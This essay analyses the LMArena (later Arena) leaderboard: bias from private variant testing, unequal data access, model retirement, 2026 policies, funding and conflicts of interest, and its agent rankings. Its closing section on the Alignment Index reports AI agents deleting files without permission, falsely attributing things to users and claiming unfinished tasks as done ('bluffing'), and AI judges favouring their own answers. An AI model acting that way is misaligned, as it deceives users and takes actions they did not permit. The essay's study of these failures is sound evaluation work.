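Angelopoulos had answered the charge about luck in 2024, well before the paper. He told Latent Space that with five variants the bias was small compared with the ordinary variation among voters, and that new votes would remove it. He acknowledged that the published intervals did not account for multiple tests, but said they could be corrected by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of variants (the Bonferroni correction). This would widen a 95% interval of ±10 points to about ±13 with five variants and ±16 with 27.

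The argument about fresh votes is sound, but the bias takes time to disappear. If a model starts with 3,000 private votes and an excess of 11 points, and later votes are added to them, about 7 points remain after 2,000 fresh votes and 1 point after 27,000. The bias is largest in the first days after release, when a new model also gets the most attention. Arena could remove the bias at once by scoring a released model only on votes cast after it was chosen for release, though the margins of error would be wider at first.

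Fresh votes do not remove real differences between the variants, however. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere considered good candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap has a standard error of roughly 17, so it is probably at least partly real. A developer who releases the higher-scoring version gains an advantage that will last until voters' tastes change.

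If the true strengths of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 10 points and each score had a standard error of 5, the highest-scoring variant would be about 22 points above the group's average. About 18 of those points would reflect a real preference among voters, and only the other 4 or 5 would be due to chance and tend to disappear with more votes.

LMArena counts the lasting part of the boost from private testing as a benefit. It argues in its reply that any non-trivial boost must come from "substantial model improvements", and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In a post on X quoted by The Logic, it described private testing more narrowly, as a way to identify "which variant our community likes best". The defence works only if the variant voters like best is also the best model. If voters generally prefer the more useful answer, a developer who tests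 27 variants ends up with a more useful model and deserves its higher score. But testing also selects for length and confidence if voters reward them. Maverick is the clearest example, since Meta did not release the variant that pleased voters.

Private testing also raises a question of fairness, even if voters always judge well. A company that can afford to prepare 27 variants has more chances to find one that voters like than a company that submits one. LMArena replied that larger laboratories submit more models because they develop more, and that everyone has access under the same rules. Companies that can prepare more variants still have an advantage under those rules, although the same could be said of almost every part of AI development.

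In its first response, on social media, LMArena said that developers could not simply report their highest test score, because it published only the score of the model they released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replied that the main problem remains, because a company can still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished. He asked for a note beside each leading model showing how many variants its developer had tested and how they scored. In its longer reply, LMArena argues that the bias is small but does not offer to publish those results. Willison's argument is stronger, because such a note would let readers estimate the bias for themselves and see whether a whole model family scored well or a single variant happened to suit the voters.

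### Battles, data and retired models

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that serves its own model receives every prompt visitors send to that model, so testing more variants in more battles gives it more examples of what Arena voters ask. A developer whose model another company hosts could request only 20% of the data involving that model. Singh and colleagues estimated from the number of battles played that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%.

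LMArena accused the paper of undercounting open models. LMArena wrote that the paper had put open-source models at 8.8%, while the official share was 40.9% with open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, included. The revised paper gives 29.7% for 83 open-weight models and 8.9% for 41 models that meet its stricter definition of open source. These add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now nearly agree on the combined share. The other 61.4% of the data went to 119 proprietary models, so an average proprietary model received about 1.7 times as much data as an average open one.

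Part of that gap comes from how often the platform shows each model. On each company's busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 22% for xAI and 3.3% for the startup Reka. Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that the platform was using the sampling rule from the founders' 2024 paper, which favours the most informative pairs. LMArena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors prefer this. Weighting the votes can keep the scores fair under this policy, but it can't even out the number of prompts each company collects.

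To estimate what those prompts are worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, identical except for the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested them against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
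|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's "112%" gain is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a model, with no human votes, so the result does not carry over to the Arena. LMArena is right that nobody has measured a gain of this size on the Arena itself. But the founders' own team built ArenaHard to give developers a quick substitute for Arena votes, and its rankings have a reported correlation of 98.6% with the Arena's. A large gain on ArenaHard is therefore at least a reason to expect some gain with human voters. Arena prompts also repeat, and in Cohere's records 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

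"The Leaderboard Illusion" interprets the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the models learned the peculiarities of the Arena instead of improving in general. This conclusion goes too far, because MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and practice at open-ended conversation probably would not raise scores much even if it made a model more helpful. Open-ended prompts from another source would have been a better comparison.

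The last major complaint is about how models are retired. The organizers had officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models hardly appeared in battles any more. This was true of 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of open ones, a modest difference. These rates imply that about 54% of the inactive models were open, not the 64% the paper states elsewhere.

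Retiring models can distort the ranking because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that old and new results measure the same thing, but the questions change over time. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and a retired multilingual model cannot gain from that shift. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, in which removing one model halfway through changed the final order. The simulated models had extreme strengths and weaknesses, with one beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but the paper does not measure its effect on the real leaderboard. In its reply, LMArena did not contest the count of 205 and promised to mark retired models.

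"The Leaderboard Illusion" does not address deliberate vote manipulation. Other researchers have shown that such manipulation is possible at low cost, and LMArena tries to limit it by blocking bots, capping votes per IP address and screening for abnormal voters.

### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The comparison below uses the newest policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

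| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers receive the results privately |
| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | Multiple variants allowed, limited only by the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such quota |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
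| List all retired models | A public list |

LMArena thus accepted the recommendation to list retired models, and the list dates from 15 June 2025, according to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*. The company also added permission to test multiple variants to the rules, which discloses the practice but does not limit it.

LMArena had also promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The 2026 policy instead applies the label "preliminary" to every model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. This covers more cases than LMArena had promised, but the policy requires only "enough" fresh votes, so readers can't check when the label should be removed. The label also doesn't show how many variants the developer tested.

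The rules meant to prevent a repeat of the Maverick case are stricter. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make the model public within two weeks. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or withhold the score. A developer can still withdraw an unreleased model at any time, so it can drop weak variants early and use its remaining tests on promising ones.

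Unreleased models are also allowed in up to 80% of battles. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. The 2024 policy capped the share of votes released to an unreleased model's developer at 20%. The current policy states no cap and says that Arena shares conversation data to help developers improve their models.

In mid-2025 LMArena pledged to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, so that anyone could reproduce it. Arena's April 2026 policy does not include that pledge.

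## How the project became a company, and whether its income compromises the ranking

LMArena had nothing to sell in April 2025, when Singh and colleagues accused it of favouring large AI developers. It became a company that month. By June 2026 it was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, some of it from developers whose models it ranks.

### Three rounds of funding

The move out of the university began with an investor. According to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an interview with Angelopoulos from late 2025, Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a legal entity for the project. Midha also gave it grants before the founders had committed to starting a company. They incorporated in April 2025 and raised $450 million over the next 18 months:

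| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners, Khosla Ventures |

The January valuation includes the money raised, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised the company. Later that month, LMArena changed its name to Arena. Arena announced the October round on its blog, and HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) lists the investors.

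The income comes from AI Evaluations, a paid service launched in September 2025. By December it was bringing in $2.5 million a month, an annual rate of $30 million. In June 2026, Angelopoulos announced an annual rate of $100 million in *$100M in eight months*. This rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so Arena had not yet earned $100 million. The investor Felicis had written that the company would exceed "$25M in revenue by year-end" in 2025. That must also be an annual rate, because four months at $2.5 million would total only $10 million.

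Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that Angelopoulos acknowledged the income is not recurring and depends on how much customers use. A developer unhappy with its treatment could therefore cut its spending almost at once, which gives large customers more influence than they would have under long subscriptions.

### What the customers buy

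Buyers of AI Evaluations get more detail about a model than the public table gives. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), which summarizes another interview with Angelopoulos, describes diagnostic analytics for areas such as mathematics and coding, based on tens of millions of votes. A developer can learn in which areas a new version loses to its rivals, as well as how often. In its January 2026 funding announcement, LMArena also reported demand for "diverse, fresh, and expert-level data".

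The paid service uses the same voters and voting procedure as the public leaderboard, according to business researchers at Sacra, who count more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 evaluations of public models. The two differ mainly in their publication rules, which keep test results for unreleased models private. A developer that wants a public score before general release must also give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days (Arena, 2026).

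The votes are also valuable as training data. In October 2026 Arena described training image models on 5 million of its votes, combined with scores against written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. This gain appeared on a live leaderboard, unlike the one in the training experiment by Singh and colleagues, but it concerns images, and the written criteria may explain part of it. The result suggests that a company with enough Arena votes can improve its rank without anyone tampering with the scores. The amount of voting data customers receive therefore matters as much as whether they can pay for a place on the leaderboard.

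### Customers, investors and suppliers

A developer can have models on the Arena without being a customer. Developers do not pay to join the public leaderboard, which includes models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) named OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies that tested models on the platform, but he wrote this about four months before the paid service existed.

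There is better evidence that some ranked developers now pay Arena. The company lists "model labs" among its customers, along with other businesses and software developers. Felicis reported that the world's leading model developers used the paid product. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* states that the companies Arena ranks also buy private evaluations. These descriptions establish Arena's conflict of interest, but not which developers pay or how much of its revenue comes from them.

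None of the lead investors makes AI models. UC Investments manages money for the University of California, so the university where the project began has a stake in it. The October round also brought in the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell. But some of the venture firms have stakes in companies whose models Arena ranks. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in March 2025. Both firms benefit if people trust Arena, but also if those developers' models rank well on it.

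Arena also sells its own product, Max, a router that passes tasks to other companies' models. In October 2026 it released a new version and advertised Max as matching the best models in Agent Arena, its ranking of AI agents, at 37% lower cost. Arena now both runs the ranking and uses it to promote its own product.

### The founders' defence

In Latent Space's summary, Angelopoulos says he left academia because only a company could reach the necessary scale. Most of the first $100 million was meant to pay for running the models that visitors use for free. By June 2026 Angelopoulos counted 700 million conversations and more than 82 million votes, up from about 240,000 votes in January 2024.

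Agents make the site even more expensive to run because one task can take many steps. Arena (2026) recorded 160,480 agent tasks in one week around the launch of its agent leaderboard. At an average of one dollar each, that many tasks every week would cost more than $8 million a year. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), the median cost of a coding task in November ranged from about one cent to $33.11, depending on the model. A university group would have struggled to pay for this. But the argument shows only that the project needed a lot of money, not that the money had to come from the developers it ranks.

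Angelopoulos also likens the public leaderboard to a charity. Visitors pay nothing, and developers cannot pay to have a model listed or removed. The comparison is only partly right, because the paid service analyses these visitors' votes. Their free access to models is therefore also a cost of making the product Arena sells.

The ban on paying for a place in the ranking rules out the crudest kind of corruption, but not the advantages that concerned Singh and colleagues. Arena could still give a customer more battles, tests or data without breaking that rule.

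The strongest part of the defence is that nobody would pay for evaluations based on the ranking if people stopped trusting it. Sacra therefore calls neutrality "an operating requirement". Midha adds that businesses won't rely on "systems evaluated by their own creators". Even an evaluator with a conflict of interest may be more credible than a developer testing its own model.

Reputation only discourages bias that customers might discover, though. Credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, made much the same argument before 2008, but they gave top grades to mortgage securities that later failed. Arena has less freedom to skew its ratings than those agencies did, because strangers who can't see the models' names decide each battle. The criticism of Arena is about its incentives and doesn't rest on any known case of a payment changing a score.

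### What outsiders can check

Arena has become less open as the business has grown. In their 2024 policy, the founders described the whole platform as open source, including the website and the software that served the models, so anyone could run a copy (LMSYS, 2024). In a later policy, LMArena promised open code only for evaluation and ranking, along with some data, and claimed that "anyone can audit our leaderboard" with them.

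The ranking code is still public in 2026, but few of the votes are. Between May 2025 and January 2026, LMArena evaluated more than 400 models, collected 50 million votes and released 145,000 battles, or about 0.3%. If those battles were spread evenly over 400 models, each model would appear in about 725 and its score would have a margin of error of about ±24 points, compared with ±10 for the leader in November 2026. An outsider could use them to confirm that a strong model beats a weak one, but not to confirm the order of the top models.

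| Part of the defence | What an outsider can check in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The ranking formula treats all developers alike | Yes, in the published code |
| The scores follow from the votes | Only roughly, from a small sample |
| Models get a fair share of battles | Partly, by taking part in thousands of battles |
| Nobody pays to be listed or removed | No, because the contracts are private |
| The public leaderboard runs at a loss | No, only through the company's own statements |

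Arena could make the defence much easier to test, without publishing any conversations, by naming the developers that pay it and publishing the variant counts that Willison requested. Outsiders could then see whether paying developers get more tests or more battles than others of similar size.

### Agent Arena

Arena's newer rankings do not use battles. In Agent Mode, a visitor gives a task to a single AI agent, which can search the web, write files and run commands. Arena chooses the agent's main model at random and never reveals its name. It then checks the session record for signs of success or failure.

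Arena (2026) uses four signals:

| Signal | How Arena measures it |
|---|---|
| Task completion | Whether the user's last explicit verdict on the task is approval or disapproval |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the agent's next response to a correction satisfies the user |
| Bash reliability | How quickly the agent gets a command to work after its own mistake made one fail |

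For each signal, Arena estimates how much difference the choice of model makes:

effect of model m = average outcome with m − average outcome across all models

If users approved 66% of one model's tasks and the average for all models was 60%, that model's effect would be 6 percentage points. Random assignment makes this comparison fair, because no model systematically gets easier tasks or more generous users. Arena corrects for selecting some models more often than others, gives recent sessions more weight, and averages the signals with equal weight.

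Randomization cannot guarantee that a signal measures good work. Many users may leave without approving or disapproving anything. If Arena excludes their tasks, a model that makes people give up quietly could look better than one that makes them complain.

The Coding Index results still differ usefully from the votes. On 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's Coding Index with 1,487 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon was seventh with 1,291. The text leaderboard ranked Gemini 4 Carbon above Fable 5.2. The Coding Index also shows prices, which blind votes don't reflect. The median coding task cost $33.11 with Fable 5.2 and $2.17 with Gemini 4 Carbon.

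Three of the four signals in this approach are still users' reactions, although Arena describes it as going "far beyond human preference". The agent leaderboard launched with five signals, two of them from the agent's technical record. One of those two, which penalized agents for calling tools that do not exist, is no longer in the index, so users' reactions now make up three-quarters of the score, up from three-fifths.

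### The Alignment Index

Users' reactions are least reliable when an agent misleads them. Suppose an agent claims to have tested a program it never ran. A satisfied user may approve the task and thank the agent, and both signals count in the agent's favor. Arena had found cases in its own data of agents presenting incomplete work as finished, which it called "bluffing".

The Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, counts failures of this kind directly. Arena defines three:

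- **Unauthorized action:** the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted, for instance by deleting files.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent claims to have finished a task when it has not.

The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena placed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and found that newer generations did better. Each model had about 3,300 sessions on average, which is enough to measure fairly rare failures. If a model failed in 1% of its sessions, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points.

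Accuracy also depends on how well Arena recognizes a failure. A reviewer has to compare the agent's claims with what it did, and with this many sessions, software presumably does most of the reviewing. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges pick their own answers 70% more often than humans pick them. If an AI model decides what counts as deception, it could be too lenient when judging its own sessions.

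The index implies that preference is not enough when people cannot see what a model has done, and the same applies to factual errors in chat. In July 2026 Arena introduced a leaderboard that combines preference with factual accuracy, apparently as an optional adjustment to the text and search scores. This partly addresses Surge AI's complaint about confident errors, and by introducing it Arena concedes that votes alone do not settle which answer is better.

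Arena is correcting a real weakness of votes with these additions, but they also require outsiders to trust its judgment more. Visitors decide which answer wins a battle, whereas Arena decides which signals count in the agent and alignment rankings, what qualifies as a failure and how much weight each signal gets. Dropping a signal may be sensible, but it can also change the order of models whose developers are paying customers.
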